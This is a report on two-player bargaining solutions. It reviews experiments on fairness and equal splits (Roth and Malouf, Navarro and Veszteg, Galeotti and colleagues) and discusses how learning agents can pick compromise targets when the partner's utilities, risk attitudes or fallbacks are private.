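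*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews the 1979 results. Nineteen pairs bargained anonymously by computer in each of four games. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prize, and in the other eleven both players knew both prizes. The table shows how many more tickets player 1 received than player 2, on average.

| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Limit on player 2's tickets | Players know only their own prize | Players know both prizes |
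|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| $1, $1 | 60 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | none | −2.5 | 34.6 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60 | 2.5 | 21.6 |

Players who knew only their own prizes behaved as Nash predicted. The limit of 60 tickets had almost no effect, although the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given player 1 a lead of 25 tickets. But when both players knew that the prizes were unequal, the one with the smaller prize got more tickets. A lead of 50 tickets (75 to 25) would have equalised their expected winnings, and when there was no limit, the average lead was more than two-thirds of that.

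### People equalise what they can both see

Players who didn't know each other's prizes may have followed Nash's rule, or they may have split the tickets equally because tickets were all they could compare. Roth and Malouf distinguished between these explanations with a new experiment in which 46 pairs divided chips worth money.

In some games, player 1 had to give up two chips for player 2 to get one more. Player 1 could have at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75, so Nash's rule would give them 75 and 37.5, a difference of 37.5 chips. Even when the players didn't know how much money the other's chips were worth, their shares differed by only 2 to 7 chips on average. They were splitting the chips roughly equally, which violates scale invariance.

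When both players knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much as player 1's, they could divide either the chips or the money equally. Of the 41 efficient agreements in this condition, 37 fell at one of these two divisions or between them.

Two further games tested what people do when equality is wasteful. In one, player 1 could have up to 60 lottery tickets and player 2 up to 30, with no trade-off between them. Equal gains would have meant 30 each, wasting half of player 1's tickets. Of the 19 pairs, 17 took the full 60 and 30, and only one chose equal gains. People therefore don't follow the egalitarian rule without its tie-break, at least when the waste is this obvious.

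Players don't use every number they can see as a standard of equality. In a 1981 experiment, Roth, Malouf and J. Keith Murnighan described the prizes in chips and told some players how many chips were in the other's prize, but not what those chips were worth. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that these players split the lottery tickets about equally, however many chips each could win. Players who also knew the chips' value in money moved towards equal expected winnings, as in the 1979 experiment.

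Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, sums this up as a ranking of standards. Bargainers equalise expected money if both know enough to do so, and otherwise they equalise lottery tickets. Equalising the chips in the prizes ranks last. Experience outside the laboratory gives money a meaning that chips don't have.

### When one player hides a prize

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested whose knowledge of the prizes affects bargaining. One player could win $20 and the other $5, so equal expected winnings required 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player. The experimenters told neither player, one player or both players what both prizes were, and varied whether the players knew who had this information.

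The agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew the other player's prize. Pairs usually split the tickets about equally if the $5 player didn't know it. If the $5 player did, agreements moved more than halfway towards equal expected winnings, according to Crawford.

Players were allowed to reveal their prizes, but when only the $20 player knew both, that player usually kept quiet. Many $5 players suspected that something was unfair, and most still settled for 50 tickets. A desire to be fair does not easily explain this, because the $20 players knew which split would equalise the winnings and withheld the prize value the $5 players needed to propose it.

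Crawford suggests that ideas of fairness help people coordinate. Any split of the tickets is better for both players than no deal, but each could get more by holding out if the other gave way. An equal split gives them an outcome they can both settle on. A $5 player who rejects 50 tickets on mere suspicion has no obvious alternative to propose and may end up with nothing.

The disagreement rates in Roth and Murnighan's experiment, as given in the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, fit this account fairly well. When neither player knew the other's prize or what the other had been told, only 8% of games ended without a deal. When the $5 player secretly knew both prizes, 33% did. The $5 player then had a reason to ask for more than half, but the $20 player couldn't tell whether that player knew the prizes or was bluffing.

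Information has a similar effect in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* measures the gap between a buyer's share and a seller's, counting a rejected offer as a gap of zero. The average gap was about 10 percentage points when both knew the amount at stake, and about 20 when either of them didn't.

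### Equal payoffs or equal gains?

In all the experiments above, the two players had the same fallback in money, so equal payoffs meant equal gains. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, gave players different fallbacks to separate equal payoffs from equal gains. They recruited 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all of them students, and had pairs divide 150 virtual hens between two farms. The players sold the eggs for real money, at a euro cent or a yen each. Each pair had five minutes to chat and make offers, and players changed partners after every round.

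In one round, player 1's hens laid one egg each and player 2's laid two. If they failed to agree, each player would keep 30 hens, worth 30 to player 1 and 60 to player 2. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each player 75 hens, for payoffs of 75 and 150. The egalitarian solution equalises the gains, for payoffs of 90 and 120. The most common agreement gave each player a payoff of 100, a gain of 70 for player 1 and 40 for player 2.

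Navarro and Veszteg compared the agreements from all 12 bargaining situations with several rules, including equal division, which ignores fallbacks, and "deal-me-out". Deal-me-out also divides payoffs equally unless that would leave someone below their fallback, in which case that player gets exactly the fallback and the partner gets the rest. Navarro and Veszteg didn't test the utilitarian rule.

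| Rule | Agreements that match exactly | Average distance from the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the rules often give the same result. Equal division has the most exact matches, but it is far off when the fallbacks are very unequal. Among the solutions this report compares, the egalitarian one is closest on average, though the Nash solution has slightly more exact matches. Deal-me-out, which treats a fallback as a minimum and otherwise ignores it, does better than both.

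The study also supports most of Nash's axioms. About 99% of agreements used all the hens, and when the two players' positions were identical, about 90% of pairs split the hens equally. In some rounds, the experimenters taxed any income one farm earned above a limit. When the tax affected only outcomes that pairs hadn't been choosing, agreements barely changed, as independence requires. When it ruled out the usual agreement, the taxed player generally earned less, as individual monotonicity requires. Scale invariance was again the axiom that clearly failed.

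### How much a better fallback is worth

People sometimes accept less than their fallback. In another round of the hen experiment, one player could walk away with 180 and the other with 30, while an equal split paid 100 each. More than half of the agreements in that round gave one player less than they would have got by leaving. Of the four solutions, only the utilitarian rule predicts this, and only when it ignores fallbacks.

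Weaker players often secured equal payoffs by proposing them at the start and refusing anything less. Stronger players gave in more readily when they had to give up less. About 32% of agreements were equal when equality required the stronger player to give up 17% of their fallback, compared with about 19% when it required giving up 44% and none when it required giving up 62%.

Smaller differences in fallbacks also have less effect than bargaining theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2011) drew fallbacks at random and told both players what they were. When two risk-neutral players divide a fixed sum, the Nash and egalitarian solutions both raise a player's payoff by half of any increase in their fallback. According to Navarro and Veszteg, the experiment's estimate was about 35% instead of half. Anbarci and Feltovich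 show that standard expected-utility models can't explain this weak response, even with risk aversion, but that concern for the other player's payoff can.

People may also settle on equal shares because they can't work out who is in the stronger position. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) had groups of three divide a prize by majority vote, so a proposer needed only one other person's vote. In theory, there is a weak partner who should accept very little, but working out who that is takes more steps of reasoning when the group can vote on up to three proposals instead of one.

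Students at the California Institute of Technology who picked a weak partner offered an equal split 9% of the time in games with a single proposal and 62% of the time in games with up to three. At the University of California, Irvine, the figure rose from 12% to as much as 90%. In the longer games, voters gave more weight to fairness, and an equal offer to one partner was close to the best a selfish proposer could do, so generosity alone can't explain the change.

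The experiment gives a reason to expect equal proposals when a relationship is long and the parties' bargaining positions are hard to judge. It doesn't test the four solutions, because three people voting by majority face a different problem from two people making a deal.

### When equality becomes expensive

In many experiments the players divide a fixed sum, so an equal split doesn't reduce the total. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) varied how much equality reduced the total. They had 112 people at the University of East Anglia bargain in 22 games with changing partners. In each game, two partners had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three fixed pairs of payoffs, and got nothing if they failed. Payoffs were in points, and 20 points were worth £1.

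The table shows some of the games with two options. The third column shows how many points one player gains from the unequal option for each point the other gives up.

| Equal option | Unequal option | Points gained per point given up | Chose equal | Chose unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 40, 120 | 1 | 93% | 2% |
| 70, 70 | 40, 120 | 1.7 | 91% | 9% |
| 50, 50 | 40, 70 | 2 | 61% | 36% |
| 60, 60 | 40, 120 | 3 | 64% | 30% |
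| 50, 50 | 40, 120 | 7 | 32% | 59% |
| 50, 50 | 40, 240 | 19 | 30% | 61% |
| 40, 40 | 40, 120 | nothing given up | 5% | 93% |

If points are utilities, the egalitarian solution picks the equal option in every row except the last, where its tie-break selects (40, 120). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions always pick the same option when there are only two, and they pick the equal one only in the first two rows. The utilitarian rule ranks the two options equally in the first row and picks the unequal one in all the others.

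None of the four solutions fits the whole table. Most pairs chose equality when the favoured player would have gained up to three points for each point the other lost, which the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and utilitarian solutions don't predict. Most gave up equality when the ratio reached seven, which the egalitarian solution doesn't predict, though nearly a third of pairs still chose it at 19 to 1. In the two-project game, player 1 gains two units for each unit player 2 gives up, so most pairs would probably choose project A.

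Galeotti and colleagues also found evidence against independence, which requires that a pair that would choose (50, 50) from three options also choose it when one of the other two is removed. When the options were (50, 50) and (40, 120), 32% of pairs chose equality. Adding the mirror image, (120, 40), raised this to 46%. Across all the games, the average share choosing equality rose from 35% to 40%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

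The equal option seems to gain appeal as a compromise between two extremes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allows for this. Without (120, 40), player 1's best payoff is 50, so (50, 50) gives player 1 their maximum and player 2 less than half of theirs. When (120, 40) is available, both players fall equally short of their maximums at (50, 50). Nydegger and Owen's 60-cent limit couldn't show this effect very well, because splitting the dollar equally was fair and didn't reduce the total.

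### Equal money is not equal utility

Most of these experiments record only money, while the four solutions are defined on utilities. Two students who take 40 cents each may gain about the same utility, but two people with very different incomes may not. The experiments therefore show that people often equalise money, but not that they would equalise utility if they could observe it.

Money can also be a poor measure of utility when people care about their partner's payoff. If the player with the more valuable chips dislikes being ahead, getting 60 cents while the other gets 30 gives that player less utility than the 60 cents suggests. The Nash solution for the players' true utilities might then be 40 cents each. Lottery tickets don't solve this problem, because they measure utility correctly only when players care solely about their own prize.

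Galeotti and colleagues calculated how many people would have to care about more than their own payoff for each theory to fit the results. When the options were (50, 50), (40, 70) and (70, 40), selfish players should have chosen an unequal option under the Nash solution, but 71% of pairs chose the equal one. For each of those pairs to include someone who dislikes inequality, at least 46% of participants would have to dislike it. When the options were (50, 50), (40, 240) and (240, 40), selfish players should have chosen the equal option under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but about half of the pairs agreed on an unequal one. To explain this, about 29% of people would have to be willing to give up some of their payoff so that their partner gains more.

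Neither figure is absurd, so data on money alone can't rule out either solution in these games. The compromise effect is harder to explain with the Nash solution. Adding (120, 40) to the list can't make the Nash solution favour (50, 50) more strongly, however much people care about each other, unless the list changes how much they value each option.

People of similar means will often accept an equal split of money, whatever utilities explain their choice. An agent that sees only money can still use this finding.

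### Small stakes, students and culture

The sums were small, and people might care less about equality if they had more to lose. Anbarci and Feltovich tested this by making the amount at stake four times as large. People still responded too little to their fallbacks, but even the larger amount was small. The hen experiment and the British one both suggest that people give up equality when keeping it means losing more, so equal splits may be less common in a negotiation over a salary or a house.

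Almost all the participants were students, so the experiments provide little evidence about older people or experienced negotiators. Agranov and colleagues compared two universities whose students differ in mathematical ability. The more mathematical group moved towards equality less, but still moved a long way, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't just a result of confusion.

Culture made little difference to how often people divided equally in two large, rich cities. Equal division accounted for 45% of agreements in Paris and 46% in Tokyo. The cities differed more when equality was costly. In the round with fallbacks of 180 and 30, only about a third of agreements in Paris gave both players at least their fallbacks, compared with 62% in Tokyo.

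Navarro and Veszteg also checked whether the story about farms had influenced people. They repeated the experiment with 84 new volunteers, replacing the hens with tokens and the taxes with exchange rates, and got much the same results.

### From one deal to many

In these experiments, people bargain over one deal at a time, usually with a stranger, whereas partners in a repeated game can take turns getting the larger share. Some participants tried this anyway. In Paris, one player got 130 of the 150 hens by persuading a partner that they could even things out later, although the experimenters changed the pairs after every round.

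Other pairs used chance instead of taking turns. When Galeotti and colleagues offered pairs a choice of (50, 50), (40, 120) and (120, 40), many who chose an unequal option played rock-paper-scissors by chat to decide who would get the 120. The loser almost always kept the agreement, although nothing forced them to. Before playing rock-paper-scissors, each player could expect 80, so these pairs treated each other equally while getting the largest total. In a repeated game, they could get the same average by alternating. The unequal agreements in that game are therefore weak evidence against the egalitarian solution. People almost never used rock-paper-scissors when there was only one unequal option, so the games in the table above are a better test.

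Experience can also change which division people expect. The *Nash Bargaining* slides describe a 25-game experiment in which Roth and Françoise Schoumaker paired players who could win $40 with players who could win $10. One group always played against people. The other two unknowingly played their first 15 games against a computer, which trained one group to expect 80% of the tickets to go to the $10 player, equalising expected winnings, and the other to expect an even split of the tickets. Players in these two groups then played ten games against people from their own group, who could see how they had fared in their last five games against the computer.

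Roth and Schoumaker found that players with different expectations got different payoffs, even though the prizes and rules were the same. Either division could last once both players expected it. What a person accepts may therefore depend as much on their earlier partners as on the payoffs.

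## How can an agent choose a target when it does not know the other person's utilities?

An agent can often see its partner's payoffs without knowing what they are worth to the partner. It may not know the scale of the partner's utility relative to its own, the shape of that utility, or the partner's fallback. The partner may also care about fairness, in which case their utility depends on what the agent gets.

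Each rule needs a different part of this information.

| Rule | Relative scale | Shape | Fallbacks | Each player's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Only to check that both would accept | No |
| Equal division of visible payoffs | No | No | Only to check that both would accept | No |

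An agent can divide visible payoffs equally without knowing either player's utilities, and people often do this when they bargain over money. In the two-project game, this rule selects project A in every round, for payoffs of (5, 5). But it doesn't guarantee equal gains in utility, and it requires a common unit that both players can see, so it doesn't help when one player receives money and the other receives free time.

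The table has no column for fairness because a concern for fairness is part of a player's utility, but this concern can change the target a lot. Suppose player 2 loses half a unit of utility for each unit by which player 1's average payoff is ahead. The Nash target for the visible payoffs, (7.5, 3.75), is then worth only about 1.9 to player 2, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky target, (9, 3), is worth no more to player 2 than staying out. The Nash solution for the players' actual utilities is always A. An agent that ignores player 2's dislike of being behind would therefore misapply the Nash rule, even if it knew the monetary payoffs exactly.

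### How far small mistakes move the target

Suppose a unit of player 2's payoff counts 1.9 times as much as a unit of player 1's, and player 2's fallback is 0. The table shows player 2's average payoff, in the original units, when the agent gets one of these numbers slightly wrong.

| What the agent believes | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3.85 | 3.75 | 3 | 0 |
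| The scale factor is 2.1 | 3.66 | 3.75 | 3 | 5 |
| Player 2's fallback is 0.5 | 4.09 | 4 | 3.24 | 0 |

The utilitarian target jumps from always B to always A because the true scale factor and the estimate fall on opposite sides of 2. At the true scale, this mistake lowers total utility only slightly, from 15 to 14.5. But such errors can ruin coordination. If two utilitarian agents estimate the factor at 1.9 and 2.1, one plays B while the other plays A, and both get nothing.

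A small mistake about the shape of a player's utility function slightly changes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky targets. If player 2's utility is their total earnings raised to the power 0.9, which makes them mildly risk averse, the correct Nash target gives player 2 about 3.55 instead of 3.75. Their Kalai–Smorodinsky payoff falls from 3 to about 2.9.

A mistake about the fallback can reduce an agent's payoff much more, because the partner may refuse. Suppose player 2's fallback is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If player 1 proposes the Nash target for a fallback of 0, player 2 accepts only half the time, and player 1 expects 3.75 per round. If player 1 instead proposes playing A every round, it gets a certain 5. An agent that is unsure of its partner's fallback therefore has a selfish reason to make a more generous offer.

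### Learning payoffs that are noisy but public

Sometimes the agent can learn the payoffs by playing. Tossou and colleagues designed UCRG (Upper Confidence for Repeated Games) for players who start without knowing the average reward from any joint action. Each joint action gives each player a random reward between 0 and 1. When all players use UCRG, they find the egalitarian target as follows.

1. For each joint action, they average each player's rewards so far and add a margin for error. With the allowed chance of error set at 1%, the margin is about 0.15 after 100 trials and 0.015 after 10,000.
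2. They estimate both security levels and subtract them to get the gains.
3. They compute the egalitarian target as if the optimistic estimates were true. Since this takes at most two joint actions, they only have to check every pair.
4. They play those joint actions in the right proportions until they have doubled the number of times they have tried one of them. Then they return to step 1.

The optimism makes the players explore, because a joint action they have rarely tried has a wide margin and so looks attractive until they learn more about it. If a security level or the target is still too uncertain, they play the joint action that contributes most to that uncertainty.

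Tossou and colleagues measure success by regret, which is how much less a player has earned than the egalitarian target would have given them from the start, and they count the larger of the two players' regrets. After T rounds, UCRG's regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3). If we ignore constants and logarithms, regret is 100 units after 1,000 rounds and 10,000 units after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A learner facing a similar problem alone can usually keep its regret to about √T, or 1,000 units after a million rounds.

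No algorithm can improve much on T^(2/3) in this problem, because two almost identical games can have very different egalitarian targets. In the game below, the payoffs in the bottom-left cell are either (0.5, 0.5) or (0.51, 0.51).

| | Player 2 picks left | Player 2 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks top** | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Player 1 picks bottom** | 0.5, 0.5 or 0.51, 0.51 | 0.5, 0.5 |

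If the cell gives player 1 0.5, player 1 gets 0.5 whatever happens. The tie-break then selects top-left, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1. If the cell gives player 1 0.51, player 1 can get more than 0.5, and the egalitarian target uses bottom-left in 98% of rounds. This change of 0.01 in one cell reduces player 2's payoff from 1 to about 0.52.

It takes about 10,000 trials to tell an average of 0.5 from one of 0.51. If the players run those trials and the cell's average is 0.5, player 2 loses about 5,000 units. If they skip the trials and the average is 0.51, player 1 loses about 0.01 per round, or nearly 10,000 units over a million rounds. Both losses are of the order of T^(2/3). In such cases, UCRG favours a joint action that gives one player much more, as long as the other stays within a small tolerance of the egalitarian payoff.

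Tossou and colleagues leave open whether agents could learn the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in the same way. Neither rule avoids the difficulty in this game. If the cell's payoff is 0.51, both solutions are an even mixture of top-left and bottom-left, with payoffs of (0.505, 0.755). If it is 0.5, player 1 can't gain anything, so every outcome has a Nash product of zero and maximizing the product doesn't single out a target.

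The guarantee is also useful only over many rounds. In a game with four joint actions and a 1% chance of failure, the bound on regret after 10,000 rounds is still larger than 10,000, the most a player could have earned. In experiments of 100,000 rounds, UCRG's regret was below this worst-case bound. It was also lower than that of a simpler method that tries every joint action a set number of times and then commits to a target.

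UCRG's most important assumption is that both players see both rewards after every round. It also assumes that the two players' rewards are comparable, and it knows in advance whether its partner is a copy of itself. UCRG estimates utilities from noisy rewards that it can observe, so an agent whose partner keeps their utilities private needs another method.

### Compromising without seeing the partner's payoffs

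Some learning agents reach compromises while seeing only their own payoffs. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) contrasts these agents with UCRG. The earlier agents need less information than UCRG, but their designers assumed that each joint action always yields the same payoff.

The idea comes from Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), who studied players with an aspiration level like the one S++ uses. A player considers switching actions only after a payoff below the aspiration level, which adjusts with experience. Karandikar and colleagues showed that in a class of games where each player has two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma, such players end up cooperating most of the time if their aspirations adjust slowly and only rarely change at random.

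Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the method to more players and actions. Their agent follows three steps:

1. Start with a high aspiration.
2. If the last payoff met the aspiration, repeat the action. Otherwise, pick an action at random.
3. Move the aspiration slightly towards the payoff just received, for example by 1% of the difference.

In the two-project game, two of these agents would begin by playing mostly at random while their aspirations fell. Player 2's aspiration would approach 0 but never reach it, so B would never satisfy player 2. Once both aspirations were below 5, the agents would settle on A the next time they both chose it. They would reach the egalitarian target without knowing each other's payoffs or even seeing each other's actions. But they couldn't reach the Nash target, because agents using this method can learn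 only to repeat a single joint action, not to follow a cycle.

Stimpson and Goodrich tested their agents in a game where each player divides some tokens between a private goal and a group goal. Everyone does best if all the tokens go to the group, but each player gains by holding some back. Pairs of agents usually contributed everything or nearly everything. Against partners who never contributed, the agents learned to stop contributing. With ten players and several possible contributions, the average reward fell towards half of the maximum, which is what random contributions would achieve.

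Full contribution is the Nash solution of this game, but the game is symmetric, and the other three rules select the same outcome. The experiment shows that the agents can find an efficient compromise, but not that they favour the Nash solution over the other three.

*Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2004) proved that, in most games, such agents can make the chance of a nearly efficient outcome as high as they like by adjusting their aspirations slowly enough. The proof doesn't cover some games in which a player has a safe action that always gives a fairly high payoff. That player can settle for it before finding anything better.

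A satisfied agent also occasionally raises its aspiration so it can respond when the game changes. In a token game with two players and four actions each, the agents settled on full contribution 86.6% of the time and on a closely related efficient outcome 8.4% of the time. In a battle of the sexes with payoffs of (4, 3) and (3, 4), they spent half their time at each player's preferred outcome.

That is an even split only in the long run. With the experiment's settings, the agents stay at one outcome for an average of at least 500 rounds before either reopens the search. A player who starts at the less favourable outcome could wait a long time for the better one, whereas plain alternation would give it to them in the next round.

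M-Qubed, from *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011), also sees its partner's actions. It still can't tell what kind of game it is playing, because the same table of its own payoffs can belong to a game of pure conflict, shared interests or something in between. M-Qubed starts with high estimates of what each action will eventually earn and lowers them with experience. As its losses build up, it becomes more likely to play the strategy that guarantees its security level, which it can work out from its own payoffs alone.

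Crandall and Goodrich proved that M-Qubed's long-run average payoff is at least its security level against any partner. When it played a copy of itself, its payoffs approached those of the Nash solution in many games. They measured this with a "level of compromise", which is 1 when a player earns its payoff in the Nash solution. This scale can be misleading, since permanent mutual defection still scores 0.71 in their prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 0.6 and mutual defection pays 0.2.

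These learners can find an acceptable outcome without measuring each other's utilities, but it takes them many rounds of failed coordination, and they can't give their partners a reason for the outcome they reach. If the partner is a person who will stay for only 20 rounds, asking about their preferences would be quicker.

### Why partners may not answer truthfully

If an agent asks its partner about their utilities and then applies a bargaining solution, the partner can benefit from lying, and the best lie depends on which solution the agent uses.

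Players can gain by exaggerating their gains to a utilitarian agent, which favors players with larger utility scales, and by understating them to an egalitarian agent, which favors players with smaller ones.

Lies about the scale of a utility function have no effect under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, but lies about its shape do. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two people divide a pie, the first risk neutral and the second with utility equal to the square root of their share. The Nash solution gives the first person two-thirds. If the second person also claims to be risk neutral, the Nash solution splits the pie evenly, and the second person's share rises from a third to a half.

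Crawford and Varian (1979) analysed this kind of lie in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Kıbrıs (2002) explains in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that when everyone knows how the players rank the outcomes, a player's best claim under the Nash rule is the least risk-averse utility that others would believe. This is the best claim whatever the other player says. If the players are dividing a single good, they both claim to be risk neutral and get equal shares.

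The agent would have reached the same result by dividing the good equally without asking anyone. In the two-project game, lies of this kind lead to (7.5, 3.75), the target a Nash agent would choose if it treated money as utility. So an agent gains nothing by asking when partners are likely to lie about risk.

The agent may also not know which goods its partner prefers, in which case no single lie is always best. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two people who divide several goods and choose what preferences to report. One possible division is the one they would reach if they had equal budgets and bought the goods they truly prefer, at prices that make their purchases add up to exactly what is available. The paper shows that this division is an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game under a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.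 It is also fair in the sense that neither person would rather have the other's share, because each could have bought it with the same budget.

Lying can still do harm despite Sobel's result. Kıbrıs notes that the reporting game can have inefficient outcomes. When players bargain over a public good, which both of them use, even the equilibria with the simplest reports can be inefficient unless the players' preferences meet an extra condition. A joint project is more like a public good than a pile of goods to divide, so an agent in a repeated game can't count on its partner's lies leading to a fair outcome.

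### When only the fallback is private

Suppose the agent knows how much its partner values every agreement but not what the partner would get without one. If the agent asks, and offers more to a partner who reports a good alternative, the partner has a reason to exaggerate. In the two-project game, a Nash agent would raise player 2's payoff from 3.75 to 4.75 if player 2 reported a side job that pays 2, so a player 2 with no job would report one too.

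van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, show how general this problem is. If the players' fallbacks are statistically independent, no procedure that always ends in an efficient agreement can give a player a better expected payoff for having a better fallback. Any report that earned better terms would attract everyone.

Van Damme and Lang prove that correlation between the players' fallbacks makes no difference when the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line and every combination of fallbacks is possible. This holds even though, if player 2 usually has a good fallback when player 1 has a bad one, player 1 has some reason to believe player 2's claim to have a good one. Correlation can make a difference when the line bends.

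Suppose two players bargain over a dollar that they can't divide, so they can only agree on each player's chance of getting it. If they don't agree, each gets 25 cents. Player 1 is risk neutral, while player 2 is cautious and values a certain 25 cents as highly as a 45% chance of the dollar. If these attitudes to risk were public, the Nash solution would give player 2 a 60% chance of the dollar. If they are private but both players are known to prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement, every efficient and symmetric procedure must use the fair coin toss.

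An agent therefore has to choose between always reaching an efficient agreement and responding to private fallbacks. Ignoring unverified claims about fallbacks is simpler, and it works as long as the offer is at least as good as every fallback the partner might plausibly have.

### Bargaining solutions for private information

Game theorists have also extended the Nash solution to players with private information. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten did so in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972), and Myerson proposed a different extension in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984). One of Myerson's axioms concerns problems that the players could settle by choosing at random who dictates the terms. Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal studied the problem of an uninformed arbitrator in *Arbitration of two-party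 disputes under ignorance* (1978).

de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, compare the solutions in an example. A laptop maker and a chip supplier will share the profit from a new laptop. The supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and the maker knows the same about its other components. Each thinks the other's parts are equally likely to be old or new. The profit is $12 million with old components, $15 million with new components and a new chip, and $9 million with new components and an old chip. The maker is risk neutral, and the supplier's utility is the square root of its money.

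The table shows the supplier's payment in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Old chip, old components | Old chip, new components | New chip, old components | New chip, new components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution once the facts are known | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Harsanyi and Selten | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Myerson | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Applying the ordinary Nash solution after the facts are known always gives the supplier a third of the profit. This is inefficient at the time of the negotiation because the supplier's pay depends on the maker's components, a risk that the supplier dislikes and the maker could bear without being worse off.

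Both other solutions remove the risk. Harsanyi and Selten's solution maximises a product of the players' expected utilities, weighted by the probability of each thing a player might know. In this example, it pays the supplier the same amount for either chip. Myerson's solution pays a third of the profit that the supplier could expect given its own chip, so a supplier with a better chip earns more. In general, Myerson's solution balances efficiency and equality on adjusted scales of utility, which Myerson calls "virtual utility" in a companion paper, *Cooperative games with incomplete information* (1984).

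De Clippel and colleagues also model the negotiation itself. Each side proposes a contract, then decides whether to insist on it or be willing to accept the other's. Insisting carries a small risk that the deal falls through. As that risk shrinks, the efficient outcomes approach Myerson's solution under fairly mild conditions. This is a reason to prefer Myerson's solution to Harsanyi and Selten's.

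This result assumes that the private facts become public or verifiable when the players carry out the agreement. An agent in a repeated game can sometimes arrange this. For example, it could agree to (5.5, 4.75) if player 2 later produces a payslip for the side job and (7.5, 3.75) otherwise, which removes player 2's reason to lie. A payslip cannot prove how much player 2 dislikes risk, so this approach suits private fallbacks better than private utilities.

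### Inferring utilities from choices

Choices are harder to fake than reports because a false choice leaves the person with an outcome they like less. Past agreements alone reveal little about utilities, since almost any agreement would be the Nash solution for some pair of utilities. The agent therefore needs to set up choices that reveal more.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) describes a mediator who learns players' payoffs by offering payments. The mediator offers a player a bonus for one action and adjusts it to find the smallest amount that gets the player to choose that action. This amount equals how much lower the action's payoff is than that of the player's best action. Meanwhile, the mediator pays the other players to keep their actions almost fixed.

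The method shows how a player compares their own actions, given what the others do, but not how much they like what the others do. In the two-project game, the mediator would find that player 2 doesn't care which action to take when player 1 picks B. It would find the same thing if player 2 received 7 whenever player 1 picked B, but then choosing B together would give payoffs of (15, 7), and all four rules would select it. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to let player 2 choose between whole plans, such as always A and always B.

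*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons of this kind. A mediator proposes a small change to the current plan, and each player answers yes, no or indifferent. With enough answers, the mediator can work out the direction in which each player would most like to move.

Gupta and colleagues prove that this information isn't enough to find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in general. In their example, two players choose a point between 0 and 1, where player 1 wants 0 and player 2 wants 1. Each player's loss is the square of the distance from their preferred point, and each loses 1 if they disagree. Both solutions select 0.5. If player 1's loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. But player 1 still prefers every move towards 0, so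 both players give the same answers as before.

Adding the two preferred directions doesn't work either, because they are opposite and equally strong, so they cancel and the plan stays wherever it started. Gupta and colleagues propose the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS), which gives a player's direction more weight the further the plan is from that player's favourite. DiBS selects 0.5 in both versions of the example. In the two-project game, where player 1's favourite is always B and player 2's is always A, it would select alternation, with payoffs of (10, 2.5).

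Shapley proved that no acceptable two-player rule can depend only on how the players rank the outcomes. His proof covers rules that use only utilities, so it doesn't rule out DiBS, which also uses distances between plans. The designer has to decide how to measure those distances. If the agent described each mixture by the square of the share of rounds spent on B, instead of the share itself, it would choose B in about 71% of rounds rather than half. DiBS also doesn't account for fallbacks, so it would still choose alternation if player 2 had a side job that pays 3 and would therefore reject it. With DiBS, the designer has to judge how to describe plans instead of judging utilities, which may be easier when both players accept a natural description.

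### Offering several targets

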